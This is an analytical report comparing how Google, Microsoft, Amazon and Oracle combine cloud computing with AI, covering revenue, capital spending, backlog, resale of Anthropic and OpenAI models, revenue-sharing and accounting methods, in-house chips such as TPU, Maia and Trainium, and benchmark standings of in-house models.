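# Cloud providers that also make AI: Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle compared

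## The businesses a cloud provider combines

Cloud computing means renting out computers over the internet. Customers run their software on machines in the provider's data centre, a building full of servers with its own power supply and cooling, and pay for what they use. The few companies that run very large data centres around the world are known in the industry as hyperscalers. This report compares four of them: Amazon, with Amazon Web Services (AWS); Microsoft, with Azure; Google, with Google Cloud; and Oracle, an old database company that now also rents out computing power for AI on a large scale.

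The four cloud providers' biggest customers include AI labs, companies whose main business is building frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. The best-known labs are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Three of the providers also build their own models. Google makes Gemini, Microsoft makes the MAI family and Amazon makes Nova. These three also sell other companies' models to their cloud customers, and each owns shares in at least one of the labs it supplies. Oracle builds no frontier model and mostly rents out machines.

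### One request, four layers

Suppose an accountant asks Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft Excel, to find the mistakes in a budget. Copilot is the application, the layer that the user sees. The accountant's employer pays Microsoft a fee for each user. In its July earnings call, Microsoft (2026) reported more than 30 million paid Copilot seats in its office software. The company has also begun to charge for some Copilot products by use.

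Copilot sends the question and the relevant part of the spreadsheet to an AI model, which works out the answer. The request goes through an API, the interface through which software sends requests to a model and the seller bills for them, usually by the token (a word or part of one). Microsoft can choose which model to use, because it offers models from OpenAI and Anthropic as well as its own. In July it told investors that a small in-house model, MAI-Code-1-Flash, matched OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on the most common Excel tasks at a much lower cost, though Microsoft made the comparison itself and has an interest in the result.

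Who gets paid depends on which model is used. If Microsoft uses its own model, it keeps the money. If it uses a hosted model, meaning another company's model that the cloud runs or sells, the lab that made the model normally earns something too. Companies often settle this with a revenue share, in which one company pays another a fixed percentage of its sales. At 20%, the partner receives $20 from a $100 sale. A cloud can pay the lab whose model it sells, or a lab can pay a cloud that backed it.

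The model in turn has to run on accelerators, chips specialised for AI calculations. Many are graphics processors (GPUs) from Nvidia. The cloud provider rents them out by the hour or under contracts that last for years. OpenAI owns both ChatGPT and the model behind it, and pays this rent to a cloud provider. When Microsoft answers the accountant with its own model on its own machines, it pays no rent, but it gives up the rent a lab could have paid for those chips at that moment.

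Cloud providers are mostly buyers when it comes to data centres and chips. They pay Nvidia for chips, construction firms for buildings and utilities for electricity. Google, Amazon and Microsoft keep some of that money by designing their own accelerators (the TPU, Trainium and Maia, respectively). Microsoft said in July that its Maia 200 chip was running both OpenAI's models and MAI models. Google now also sells hardware. Haranas (2026) reports that it places TPU systems in customers' own data centres and has a partnership with Oracle to offer them. Oracle also buys from Amazon, another rival, which listed it and OpenAI among the companies that had recently signed new AWS agreements (Amazon, 2026).

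How much a company earns from a request therefore depends on how many layers it controls. Ben Kessler, who heads a firm that sells Google's cloud services, told Haranas that Google is the only hyperscaler with the whole chain, from the chip to the finished AI agent. Kessler has an interest in promoting Google, and the Excel example counts against his claim, since Microsoft can supply everything in it from the Maia chip upwards. Oracle, by contrast, earns only the rent when a ChatGPT question runs on its cloud.

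### Training, inference and gigawatts

The accountant's question is an example of inference, which means running a finished model to get an answer. Training comes first, when engineers adjust the billions of numbers inside a model until it predicts its training data well. Training a frontier model uses many thousands of accelerators at once for weeks or months, and the lab pays for this before the model brings in any revenue. Each inference request costs a little, so the total cost grows with the number of users. Pichai (2026) reported in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that Google's model APIs were handling about 22 billion tokens a minute in July, up from 16 billion a quarter earlier. Google now makes separate chips, the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference.

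A lab may rent for either purpose. According to *甲骨文电话会*, 龙's Chinese account of Oracle's September earnings call, Oracle's co-chief executive Clay Magouyrk told analysts that OpenAI trained its GPT-6 Astra model at Oracle's site in Abilene, Texas.

Providers state their available computing capacity in watts because a site's power supply limits how many chips it can run, whatever their make. Between June and August 2026, Oracle delivered 850 megawatts of capacity to its customers, with more than 300,000 GPUs. That is a little under three kilowatts per GPU, which covers the chip and its share of the servers, network and cooling. At the same ratio, a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts, or about the output of a large nuclear reactor) would support about 350,000 GPUs. Microsoft added a gigawatt between April and June and expects to roughly double its total capacity within two years.

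Customers have already signed contracts for much of the capacity now under construction. Backlog, which company accounts call remaining performance obligations (RPO), is the value of signed contracts that a company has not yet delivered and so cannot yet count as revenue. Oracle's was $664 billion at the end of August, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Oracle Q1 FY2027* (2026), and Microsoft's commercial backlog was $677 billion a month later, according to its *FY27 Q1* results. The totals are similar, but Oracle's is much larger relative to its revenue. Microsoft's is about two years of its revenue, and the company expected in July to turn roughly 30% of it into revenue within twelve months. Oracle's is more than seven times the $90 billion in revenue that it forecasts for its current financial year, and it expects to need three years to deliver about half. Turning backlog into revenue also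 depends on whether customers can pay and whether the provider can finish its data centres.

### Four roles towards one lab

A hyperscaler is an AI lab's supplier when it rents computing power to the lab. It is a reseller when it sells the lab's models to its own cloud customers, usually through a catalogue such as Amazon's Bedrock or Microsoft's Foundry. It is a shareholder when it owns part of the lab, and a competitor when it offers its own models to the same customers.

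As a supplier, Microsoft increased its commercial backlog by 84% in the year to June, but by only 25% without OpenAI's contracts. As a reseller, Amazon reported that the tokens passing through Bedrock had grown nearly seventeenfold in a year. Bedrock's newest additions include OpenAI's GPT-6 models and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects six to eight frontier models of similar quality to exist side by side within two or three years, with most companies using several, according to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese report on Amazon's October earnings call. If he is right, a catalogue of only the provider's own models would be a poor product.

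A cloud provider that owns shares in an AI lab gains when the lab becomes more valuable, wherever the lab buys its computing power. Microsoft booked a gain of $3.2 billion on its Anthropic investment in the quarter to June. Amazon's Anthropic holding added $9.5 billion to its pre-tax profit in the third quarter of 2025. But Microsoft's investment in OpenAI reduced its net income by about $3.1 billion in that quarter, then added $0.2 billion a year later.

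The table shows which roles each company plays as of December 2026. A dash means there is no firm evidence that the company plays the role, though it may.

| Provider and lab | Supplier | Reseller | Shareholder | Competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google and OpenAI | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| Google and Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft and Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
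| Amazon and OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon and Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Oracle and OpenAI | Yes | – | – | No |
| Oracle and Anthropic | – | – | – | No |

Microsoft announced its investment in Anthropic only in November 2025, and Amazon announced one in OpenAI in February 2026. Both companies now have money in both labs, which are each other's main rivals, so it is hard to describe each cloud provider as backing a single lab.

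### The scale of the four

Capital spending is what a company spends on buildings and equipment, and most of it now goes to AI data centres. Amazon expects to spend $220 billion in 2026, up from $128 billion in 2025 (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Alphabet, Google's parent, expects to spend about $200 billion in 2026 and $300 billion in 2027 (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). Oracle, by far the smallest of the four, plans to spend $90 billion to $95 billion in the financial year ending in May 2027. Microsoft had forecast spending of at least $50 billion for its latest quarter but spent less (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*). The same results gave Azure's quarterly revenue for the first time.

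| Company | Latest quarter | Cloud revenue | Growth in a year | Capital spending in the quarter | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (AWS) | to 30 September 2026 | $46.0 billion | 39% | $75.9 billion | Amazon; 鲍 |
| Microsoft (Azure) | to 30 September 2026 | $33.2 billion | 48% | $45.2 billion | Bishop |
| Google (Google Cloud) | to 30 September 2026 | $30.7 billion | 103% | $51.4 billion | Gerut; Haranas |
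| Oracle (cloud infrastructure) | to 31 August 2026 | $7.4 billion | 121% | $28.5 billion | 24/7 Wall St. |

The revenue figures cover somewhat different businesses. Google's includes its office software, while Azure's excludes Microsoft's office software, which is counted in a wider "Microsoft Cloud" total of $63.9 billion. Oracle's excludes the business applications it sells over the internet. Including those, its cloud revenue grew 62% to $11.6 billion, according to 金融界's *甲骨文(ORCL.US)AI豪赌迎来回报* (2026), a Chinese report on the same results.

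The spending figures cover whole companies. Amazon's includes robots and satellites, and Google's includes data centres that serve Search and YouTube as well as cloud customers. None of the totals separates the machines a company buys for its cloud customers from those it buys for its own use.

Together the four companies spent about $200 billion in one quarter. Alphabet and Oracle each had negative free cash flow for the quarter, meaning they spent more cash than their operations brought in, and Amazon's was negative over the past twelve months. All three need paying customers, which gives them a strong reason to treat the AI labs well.

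They also have a reason to keep chips for themselves. In July Pichai described Google as still "supply constrained" in serving its own models. Jassy said in October that customers were taking up Amazon's AI chips almost as fast as it could install them. A year earlier, in October 2025, CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings* reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had told analysts that the company turned down some business, adding, "We have to fund our own R&D and model capability." Nadella said the demand was too concentrated and did not mention rivalry, but the remark suggests that Microsoft's own models and its customers' orders compete for the same budget.

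A cloud provider that competes with the AI labs renting its chips could make them wait longer or charge them more. It could also steer users of its own applications towards its in-house models, as Microsoft could in Excel. A wait for chips would be weak evidence of such treatment on its own, because every customer waits during a shortage. Oracle is a useful comparison because it has no frontier model to favour and few spare GPUs. Magouyrk put their utilisation at 97.9% over the summer. If labs wait as long at Oracle as they do at Google or Microsoft, scarcity explains the wait better than rivalry does.

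## How clouds sell other companies' models

Microsoft chooses the model behind Copilot in Excel, but a company that writes its own software has to choose one itself. Suppose a bank keeps its loan files on AWS and wants an assistant that answers its staff's questions about them. The bank could sign a contract with Anthropic and connect its software to Anthropic's API, or it could choose Claude from the list of models on Amazon Bedrock and pay through its existing monthly AWS bill. Microsoft's equivalent of Bedrock is Foundry, Google's is Model Garden, and Oracle has a smaller catalogue called OCI Generative AI (OCI is Oracle Cloud Infrastructure).

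### Who runs the model

When the bank uses Claude on Bedrock, its software sends a question and the relevant pages of a loan file to AWS. AWS checks that the sender has permission, runs Claude on its own machines, returns the answer and adds the tokens to the bill. To run Claude, those machines must hold a copy of its weights, the numbers that make up the model. AWS never gives the weights to the bank or the loan pages to Anthropic. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Claude Platform on AWS*, AWS is the data processor on Bedrock, meaning the company that handles the customer's text.

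Claude Platform on AWS is a separate product from Bedrock. The bank signs in with its AWS account and pays through AWS Marketplace, where AWS sells other firms' software, but Anthropic runs the service, handles the data and decides how many requests each customer may send. New Claude models usually arrive there on the day Anthropic releases them, whereas Bedrock follows Amazon's own schedule. The two products also have separate capacity, so if one is full, a customer can try the other. Anthropic recommends Bedrock to organisations that need AWS to be the only company processing their data.

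A cloud provider may own the chips even when the lab runs the model. Anthropic runs Claude Platform on AWS machines for customers who set up a workspace on or after 18 September 2026. For older workspaces, it may use machines outside AWS, but Amazon still bills the customer.

Microsoft sells Claude only in the lab-run form, meaning that Anthropic operates the model, either on Azure machines or on its own infrastructure (Anthropic, *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*). Azure is the default where both versions exist, but the newest model, Claude Fable 5.2, runs only on Anthropic's infrastructure. InfoQ (2026) noted in July that this particularly affects European companies, because Anthropic's assurances about where it keeps data covered Bedrock and Google's platform but not Foundry. By contrast, Microsoft itself runs OpenAI's models on Azure.

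Google offers Claude in both forms. It already ran the model on its own platform when Gerstenhaber (2026), in *Expanding Claude availability and deployment choice on Google Cloud*, announced a version that Anthropic runs. Oracle's service is more unusual because a rival cloud runs some of the models it sells. Oracle (2025) announced that it would sell Google's Gemini models, and TechRadar's *Oracle can now sell Gemini models following major Google Cloud deal* reported that they stay on Google's servers, so Oracle passes its customers' requests on to Google.

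| Offer | Who runs it and holds the weights | Whose machines | Who bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude on Bedrock | AWS | AWS | AWS |
| OpenAI models on Bedrock | AWS | AWS | AWS |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | AWS; possibly others for older workspaces | AWS Marketplace |
| Claude on Foundry | Anthropic | Azure or Anthropic's infrastructure | Azure Marketplace |
| Claude on Google Cloud, Google-managed | Google | Google | Google |
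| Claude on Google Cloud, Anthropic-managed | Anthropic | Unclear | Google |
| Gemini on Oracle | Google | Google | Oracle |

### Claude inside the customer's building

Some banks and government bodies are not allowed to send certain data to a cloud. On 2 December 2026 Amazon and Anthropic began offering them Claude on their own premises. According to Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership* (2026), the customer supplies floor space and electricity, and AWS installs and operates the servers, which use Trainium chips or Nvidia GPUs. AWS sells this package as AWS AI Factories. The customer's software calls Claude through the same Bedrock API as before, and the questions and answers stay in the building.

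Claude's weights are then also in the customer's building, though on equipment that AWS controls. Amazon says that it meets Anthropic's security requirements, and that neither its staff nor Anthropic can read what customers send. *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that customers can choose among Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, and in a few regions Fable. Amazon's announcement lists the Turkish bank Akbank and the oil company Petrobras among the organisations "looking to" use the service, but Wheatley writes that Akbank already uses it.

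Amazon promotes the arrangement mainly on regulatory grounds, but it also eases a shortage. Power and space limit how many chips a cloud can run. A customer with both to spare can supply them, and AWS doesn't have to find a site for the machines.

### Who sets the price

The clouds appear to copy the prices that OpenAI and Anthropic set for their models. When GPT-5.6 went on sale on Bedrock in July, Amazon (2026) said that its prices matched OpenAI's. AWS charges the same for Claude Platform as Anthropic does for direct access. According to an answer on the support site Microsoft Learn, Microsoft sold Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Foundry at Anthropic's standard rate with no surcharge. Clouds set the prices of their own models. Amazon released one called Ergo at the start of December, which 金 (2026), in *刚刚，“云计算一哥”首个开源大模型发布！有美版DeepSeek那味儿了*, listed on Bedrock at $1 per million input tokens and $3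 per million output tokens.

If the list price is the same everywhere, the bank's reason to buy from AWS is often a spending commitment. Large customers promise to spend a certain amount with a cloud provider over several years in return for a discount, and have to pay that amount even if they use less. Amazon counts OpenAI models on Bedrock towards these commitments. A bank that has promised AWS $10 million a year and is on track to use only $8 million can therefore use $2 million worth of GPT-6 without paying anything extra. If it bought directly from OpenAI, it would pay for the model on top of the $10 million.

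### Who keeps the money

The companies keep their contracts secret, but some terms have leaked. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Set to Pay Cloud Partners $80 Billion Through 2029* (2026), summarising a report in The Information, said Amazon had received roughly half of Anthropic's gross profit on sales through Amazon. Gross profit here is what remains of the customer's payment after the cost of running the model on Amazon's servers.

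The table follows $100 of a customer's spending on Claude. Only the half share comes from the reporting. The $40 running cost and the $5 marketplace fee are invented for illustration, and the real numbers could be quite different.

| | Claude on Bedrock (AWS runs it) | Claude Platform on AWS (Anthropic runs it) |
|---|---|---|
| Customer pays | $100 | $100 |
| Cost of running the model | $40, to AWS | $40, to AWS or another provider |
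| Amazon's cut of the sale | $30 (half of the remaining $60) | $5 |
| Left for Anthropic | $30 | $55 |
| Revenue Anthropic reports, gross method | $100 | $100 |
| Revenue Anthropic would report, net method | $70 | $95 |

On these numbers, Amazon gets $70 of every $100 that customers spend on Claude through Bedrock, though it must pay for chips and power out of that. If customers instead buy the version Anthropic runs itself, Amazon gets $45 if that version runs on AWS and $5 if it runs elsewhere. Anthropic would therefore much prefer customers to use its own version. If the real marketplace fee is closer to Amazon's cut on Bedrock, that preference mostly disappears.

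The last two rows of the table differ because a company can report such a sale in two ways. Under gross accounting, it counts the customer's whole payment as revenue and the cloud's cut as an expense, while under net accounting it leaves the cut out of its revenue. Its profit is the same either way. Anthropic uses the gross method and, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, books the cloud's cut as a sales and marketing cost. OpenAI uses the net method for some of its sales through partners such as Microsoft. If the cloud also covers the cost of running the model and pays the lab its share, a lab using the net method would report only that share, $30 in this example.

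The choice depends on which company is the principal in the sale and which is only an agent. The accounting professor Francine McKenna told Axios (*Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained*, 2026) that the test is who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the product. Anthropic considers itself the principal. That is easy to accept on Foundry, where Anthropic operates the model and handles the data. It is more debatable on Bedrock, where AWS does both and also bills the customer, although the contracts may give Anthropic responsibilities that outsiders can't see. McKenna said that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions.

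The gross method makes Anthropic look only slightly bigger next to OpenAI. In September Anthropic expected its annualised revenue (roughly, a recent month's sales times twelve) to pass $65 billion this year, and OpenAI expected to pass $40 billion. Someone familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that net accounting would lower its figure by about 6% to 10%, which would still leave it roughly $19 billion to $21 billion ahead. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, with the US regulator on 26 October. Axios expects the related paperwork to show how the company justifies the gross method.

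Anthropic paid the clouds a cut of about $1.3 million in 2024 and expected to pay around $360 million for 2025, $1.9 billion for 2026 and $6.4 billion for 2027. PYMNTS put these payments at about a tenth of Anthropic's projected revenue, so the 2026 forecast assumed sales of roughly $19 billion. Sales are now running at several times that rate. On sales of $65 billion a year, a cut of 6% to 10% would be $3.9 billion to $6.5 billion. The clouds still take in more from renting out servers. In February, Anthropic expected to pay Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $80 billion through 2029 to run Claude on theirs.

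### What the catalogues hold

Microsoft's catalogue is by far the longest. In July Microsoft counted more than 11,000 models on Foundry, from makers including OpenAI, Anthropic, the French lab Mistral and Elon Musk's xAI, as well as its own MAI family. Amazon's Bedrock has "over a hundred", the AWS executive Ruba Borno said in *AWS Rejects AI Model Monopoly, Backs OpenAI And Anthropic Models* (Haranas, 2026). The size of a catalogue is a poor guide to its quality, because only a few companies make frontier models and most of Microsoft's 11,000 must be other kinds, such as small or specialised models.

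The three big clouds now sell many of the same leading labs' models. Microsoft, Amazon and Google all offer Anthropic's Claude, and OpenAI's models are spreading too. Microsoft lost its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models this year, and Amazon's Bedrock began offering them in a limited preview in April and on general sale in June. In October, *OpenAI brings its frontier models to rival Google Cloud* (Fried, 2026) reported that Google would sell them too, with general availability planned within weeks. *OpenAI on Google Cloud Enters Private Preview as Anthropic-Run Claude Goes GA* (Digital Matters, 2026), a post on a small technology blog, said that Google was still offering them only in a private preview at the end of that month.

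Oracle's list is shorter. It sells Gemini and Meta's Llama, according to Oracle's *Generative AI Service Partners*, and PYMNTS's *Oracle Cloud Infrastructure Generative AI Service to Offer Google’s Gemini Models* reports that it also sells xAI's Grok.

The clouds are much less willing to let rivals sell their models than to sell other companies' models themselves. Google's strongest models are not on Bedrock or Foundry. *Google Cloud integra OpenAI, Gemini e Claude* (Rockweew, 2026) described Google as the only large provider with all three model families, which could not be true if AWS or Microsoft also sold Gemini. Oracle is the exception among the four, and calls itself the first hyperscaler besides Google to offer Gemini as a managed service. It is less certain whether Oracle gets Google's newest models, because its *New Regions for Google Gemini 2.5 in OCI Generative AI* (2026) listed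 only the 2.5 series in January.

Google's choice of Oracle makes commercial sense because Oracle has no frontier model to promote against Gemini. Google still runs the model, so each sale also increases use of its machines. Selling through Bedrock could increase that use too, but it would give AWS customers one less reason to open a Google Cloud account.

Microsoft sells MAI models to business customers through Foundry, and they don't seem to be in the other three companies' catalogues. Amazon has gone furthest in letting rivals sell its models, because it released Ergo with open weights. Anyone, including Microsoft and Google, can download and run Ergo, and those companies could sell it without Amazon necessarily earning anything. Amazon sells its other in-house family, Nova, through Bedrock.

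### Why a cloud stocks its rivals' models

A cloud provider can keep less money from selling another company's model than from selling its own. On the invented figures above, Amazon keeps $30 after running costs when a customer spends $100 on Claude. It would keep $60 if the customer spent that $100 on an Amazon model that cost as much to run, but it would also have had to pay to develop the model.

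But instead of taking Amazon's model, the customer might have moved to another cloud and taken its files and databases with it. Fried quotes the analyst Mike Leone, who thinks selling OpenAI's models need not hurt Google, because customers still pay Google for its platform, data services and security whichever model they choose. He also sees it as a sign of confidence, since Gemini now has to compete with OpenAI's models on the same platform. According to Axios' *OpenAI to make its models available via Amazon's servers* (2026), OpenAI is betting that it will win more business customers by offering its models on whichever cloud they already use.

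Customers seem to want several models. Microsoft (2026) reported in April that more than 10,000 customers had used more than one model on Foundry and 5,000 had used open-source ones. It also reported that the number using both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had doubled in a quarter. By July, Foundry had 100,000 customers, its revenue had more than doubled in a year, and the number of customers building with several providers' models had risen fivefold since January. Borno told Haranas that different models suit different tasks, and that AWS sells jointly with both labs. AWS has an interest in that view, because a customer who uses several models has more reason to buy them in one place.

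There is less evidence that selling models leads customers to spend more on other services. Microsoft said in July that over 17,000 customers used both Foundry and Fabric, its data analysis service, up 60% in a year. The number using both Foundry and Microsoft's PostgreSQL database grew 80%. Customers who buy a model could be moving their data to the same cloud, or large companies could be buying more of everything from Microsoft. Microsoft has not published figures that would separate the two explanations.

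Amazon's addition of OpenAI's models to Bedrock is the closest thing to a test of how a popular rival affects a cloud provider's catalogue. On 1 December, OpenAI (2026) said that in less than six months on Bedrock its models had grown faster than any other provider's. It gave no numbers, and a newcomer can grow fastest from a small base while still selling far less than Claude. Fried wrote in October that neither company had quantified the extra business. Early demand among existing customers was not overwhelming. For *OpenAI’s AWS Push Comes As Customers Embrace Rivals*, written after Amazon announced the deal, Perloff spoke to six firms that were AWS customers or advised them. They and their clients were happy with what Bedrock already offered, including Claude and Amazon's own cheaper Nova models.

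## Building models and chips in-house

Google has gone furthest in building its own models and chips. Amazon was designing AI chips years before it had a strong language model, Microsoft started late on both, and Oracle makes neither.

### Google: Gemini and the TPU

Google began running its Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) in its own data centres in 2015 and has rented it to cloud customers since 2018. AI models mostly multiply large grids of numbers, and the TPU has little circuitry for anything else. Google released its first Gemini model in December 2023.

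Google designs its models and chips together. A chip takes years to develop, so chip engineers have to guess what models will need when it is ready, and the people who build Gemini can help them guess. Those people can also choose the size of the model's layers, and how to spread it over thousands of chips, to suit the TPU's memory and wiring. The latest generation has separate chips for training and inference because Google expects the two to need different hardware. Pichai (2026), in *Q1 2026 earnings call*, said that the training chip had three times the processing power of the previous TPU, and that the inference chip gave 80% more performance per dollar.

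Google uses Gemini in its own products and sells it. In Search, Gemini writes the summaries above the results and powers a chat-like AI Mode. Pichai said the cost of Search's main AI answers had fallen by more than 30% since Google moved them to Gemini 3, and credited hardware and engineering. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Gemini app has more than a billion monthly users, 350 million more than a year ago. Cloud customers reach the same models through an API, which was handling nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in October, about three times the rate at the end of 2025. Google can therefore spread the cost of designing a chip or training a model over advertising, subscriptions and cloud sales.

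Gemini also leads to other sales for Google Cloud. Thomas Kurian, who runs the business, told analysts in October that customers who build agents (programs that carry out tasks in several steps) also buy computing, storage and databases for them, as Haranas reported. Companies that were already using Gemini Enterprise, the business version, a year earlier had more than quadrupled their spending. Google did not say how much of the increase went to Gemini.

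Gemini was well behind its rivals for much of 2026. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently, combines its results into an Intelligence Index. According to the firm's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google went more than seven months without a new closed model above its small Flash class, and the last one before that gap, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored only 30 on the index. Gemini 4 Argon scored 53 at the end of September, level with GPT-6 Astra.

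In October the firm rebuilt the index. The new version gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability, and takes 60% of the score from tests whose questions or answers are private, which makes it harder for a lab to train on them (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Argon scored 50 on this version, which is not comparable with its earlier score. Gemini 4 Carbon then took first place with 59 (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). Gemini 4 Neon, which Google released on 18 November, scored 61 and came third, behind Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

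Google ranks higher or lower on other tests depending on what they measure. Arena asks users to vote between two models' answers. On 22 November, Carbon, Argon and Neon held the top three places on its text ranking (杨, 2026, *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三*), but on its ranking for agents Fable 5.2 was first, Neon second and Argon eleventh. The research firm SemiAnalysis's GDPx test has 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra first and called Neon an impressive improvement but "still overrated". Google is clearly among the top three labs again, and it does best when people judge single answers.

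*Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) promotes the model for complex coding and analysis at a lower cost. Independent testing supports the claim about cost. On Artificial Analysis's coding test, Neon scored 59 at $6.86 a task, against 58 for both Claude Opus 5.5 at $12.61 and Fable 5.2 at $15.47. These prices are little evidence that Google's TPU chips lower its costs, since a company with Google's profits can sell a model at a loss for a while. Google also launched Argon and Carbon at half price. At the standard price, Argon cost more per task than GPT-6 Astra ($3.98 against $3.26), partly because it wrote more than twice as many tokens.

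### Microsoft: MAI and Maia

Microsoft announced its first Maia chip in November 2023 and previewed its first large MAI language model in August 2025. It had less reason to hurry because it already had OpenAI's technology. It followed with a larger launch in June 2026. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) links that launch to a revised contract that left Microsoft free to compete directly with OpenAI.

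By July Microsoft had announced more than a dozen new models for images, voice, transcription, coding and security. They included MAI Thinking 1, its first reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before answering. Microsoft said it had designed them all to be cheap to run in business use. MAI-Code-1-Flash, the small model that handles common tasks in Excel, also serves developers on GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant. Aleinikov (2026), in *Gemini 4 Neon Review*, mentions a newer Microsoft coding model, MAI Code 2, so MAI-Code-1-Flash is probably no longer the latest.

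None of these models is near the top of the independent rankings. When Artificial Analysis launched its new index on 27 October, Anthropic and OpenAI held the first five places and Google's Argon was sixth with a score of 50. MAI Thinking 1 either scored below 50 or had not been tested. No MAI model was in the top four of Arena's text ranking in November.

Microsoft instead publishes figures on savings. It said in July that Maia 200 delivered 30% better performance per dollar than the newest other hardware in its data centres, which would make the same work cost about 23% less (1/1.3 ≈ 0.77). It also said that an image model, MAI-Image-2.5, had cut GPU costs in PowerPoint by up to 84%, and that a voice model had cut them by 89% in Dynamics 365, its software for sales and customer service.

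Most of the PowerPoint saving must come from the model. Moving from the newest GPUs to Maia would cut costs by only about 23%, and Microsoft did not say whether the image model ran on Maia. An 84% cut means the new model does the job for about a sixth of the old cost, which is plausible if the old model was large and general and the new one is small and built for making images. The 84% is a maximum, so some uses saved less, and it covers only GPU costs, which are just part of the cost of running PowerPoint.

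These numbers are almost no evidence of frontier ability. A model can draw slide backgrounds very cheaply and still be useless at finding a flaw in a long contract. The Maia figure concerns the price of a calculation, whichever model performs it. Microsoft's strongest capability claim was that its security model, MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, beat Anthropic's much larger Mythos at half the cost. But Microsoft ran its model inside its own system of cooperating agents and did not say whether Mythos had the same help. Developers also accepted more of MAI-Code-1-Flash's suggestions on GitHub Copilot, though that could partly reflect the kind of task they used it for.

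Microsoft can benefit a lot from an in-house model that isn't at the frontier. Suppose Copilot receives 100 requests, 80 of them easy, and that an outside model costs $1 a request and an in-house one 20 cents (both prices are invented). Sending the easy requests to the in-house model would cut the bill from $100 to $36 ($16 for the easy requests and $20 for the rest). Nadella described a design of this kind in July, in which Microsoft keeps an application's memory, data and tools separate from the model so that it can replace any model with another. GitHub Copilot still offers OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for frontier work. MAI therefore lowers Microsoft's bill and strengthens its bargaining position, but Microsoft still needs the labs for the hardest requests.

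### Amazon: Trainium, Nova and Ergo

Amazon came to AI through chips. In 2015 it bought Annapurna Labs, a small Israeli chip design firm, for a reported $350 million (Erlichman, 2026, *Inside the lab where Amazon is taking on Nvidia*). Annapurna designed Graviton, a general-purpose processor, and Nitro, which runs AWS's internal infrastructure, before it turned to Trainium, the AI chip Amazon announced in 2020. By June, Amazon's chip business was bringing in more than $20 billion a year. That total includes more than AI chips, so it isn't comparable to Nvidia's accelerator sales.

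Trainium has stronger outside evidence behind it than Maia. *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) reports that Trainium3 now beats Nvidia's GB300 on performance per dollar in InferenceX, a SemiAnalysis test of how cheaply chips run AI models. The test doesn't compare the chips on training. Amazon said on its October earnings call that customers saved more than $2 billion in the third quarter by using Trainium and Graviton, as 龙 reported, but Amazon chose the prices used for comparison.

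Amazon's models have lagged behind its chips. Amazon launched the Nova family only in December 2024, and no Nova model was among the six leaders on Artificial Analysis's index in October. About eleven months ago it set up a group called Frontier Model Research under the executive Peter DeSantis, who also took charge of Annapurna in a reorganisation in December 2025. The group's first model is Ergo. Unlike Ergo, the earlier Nova models were closed (Faisal, 2026, *Amazon Unveils Ergo, Its First Open-Weights AI Model for Coding Agents*).

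Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but uses only 55 billion for each token. Much of the network is divided into 256 specialised parts, called experts. For each token, a routing step picks eight experts, and one more is always active. This reduces the computation needed to run a large model. Xie and colleagues called the design very conservative and praised Amazon for concentrating on its training data instead.

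Amazon (2026) marked which of Ergo's published scores came from leaderboards that other organisations run. The table includes two of those leaderboards, both tests of knowledge work, and a test of scientific tasks that Amazon ran itself. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a Chinese model.

| Model | AutomationBench-AA (independent) | Briefcase-AA (independent) | Terminal-Bench Science (Amazon's runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
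| Claude Fable 5.2 | 76.4 | 1783 | 70.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5 | 1797 | 61.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.5 | 1570 | 67.9 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 73.3 | 1672 | 35.7 |
| Ergo | 70.0 | 1615 | 21.3 |

Ergo is close to the leading models on office work, and it beat GPT-6 Astra on both independent tests, though Amazon left OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra out of its comparison. Ergo is far behind the leading models on science, and also on Amazon's internal test of very long projects, where it scored 20.5 and Fable 5.2 scored 72.6. These low scores are among the more believable numbers in the announcement, because a company has little reason to publish bad results for its own product unless they are true.

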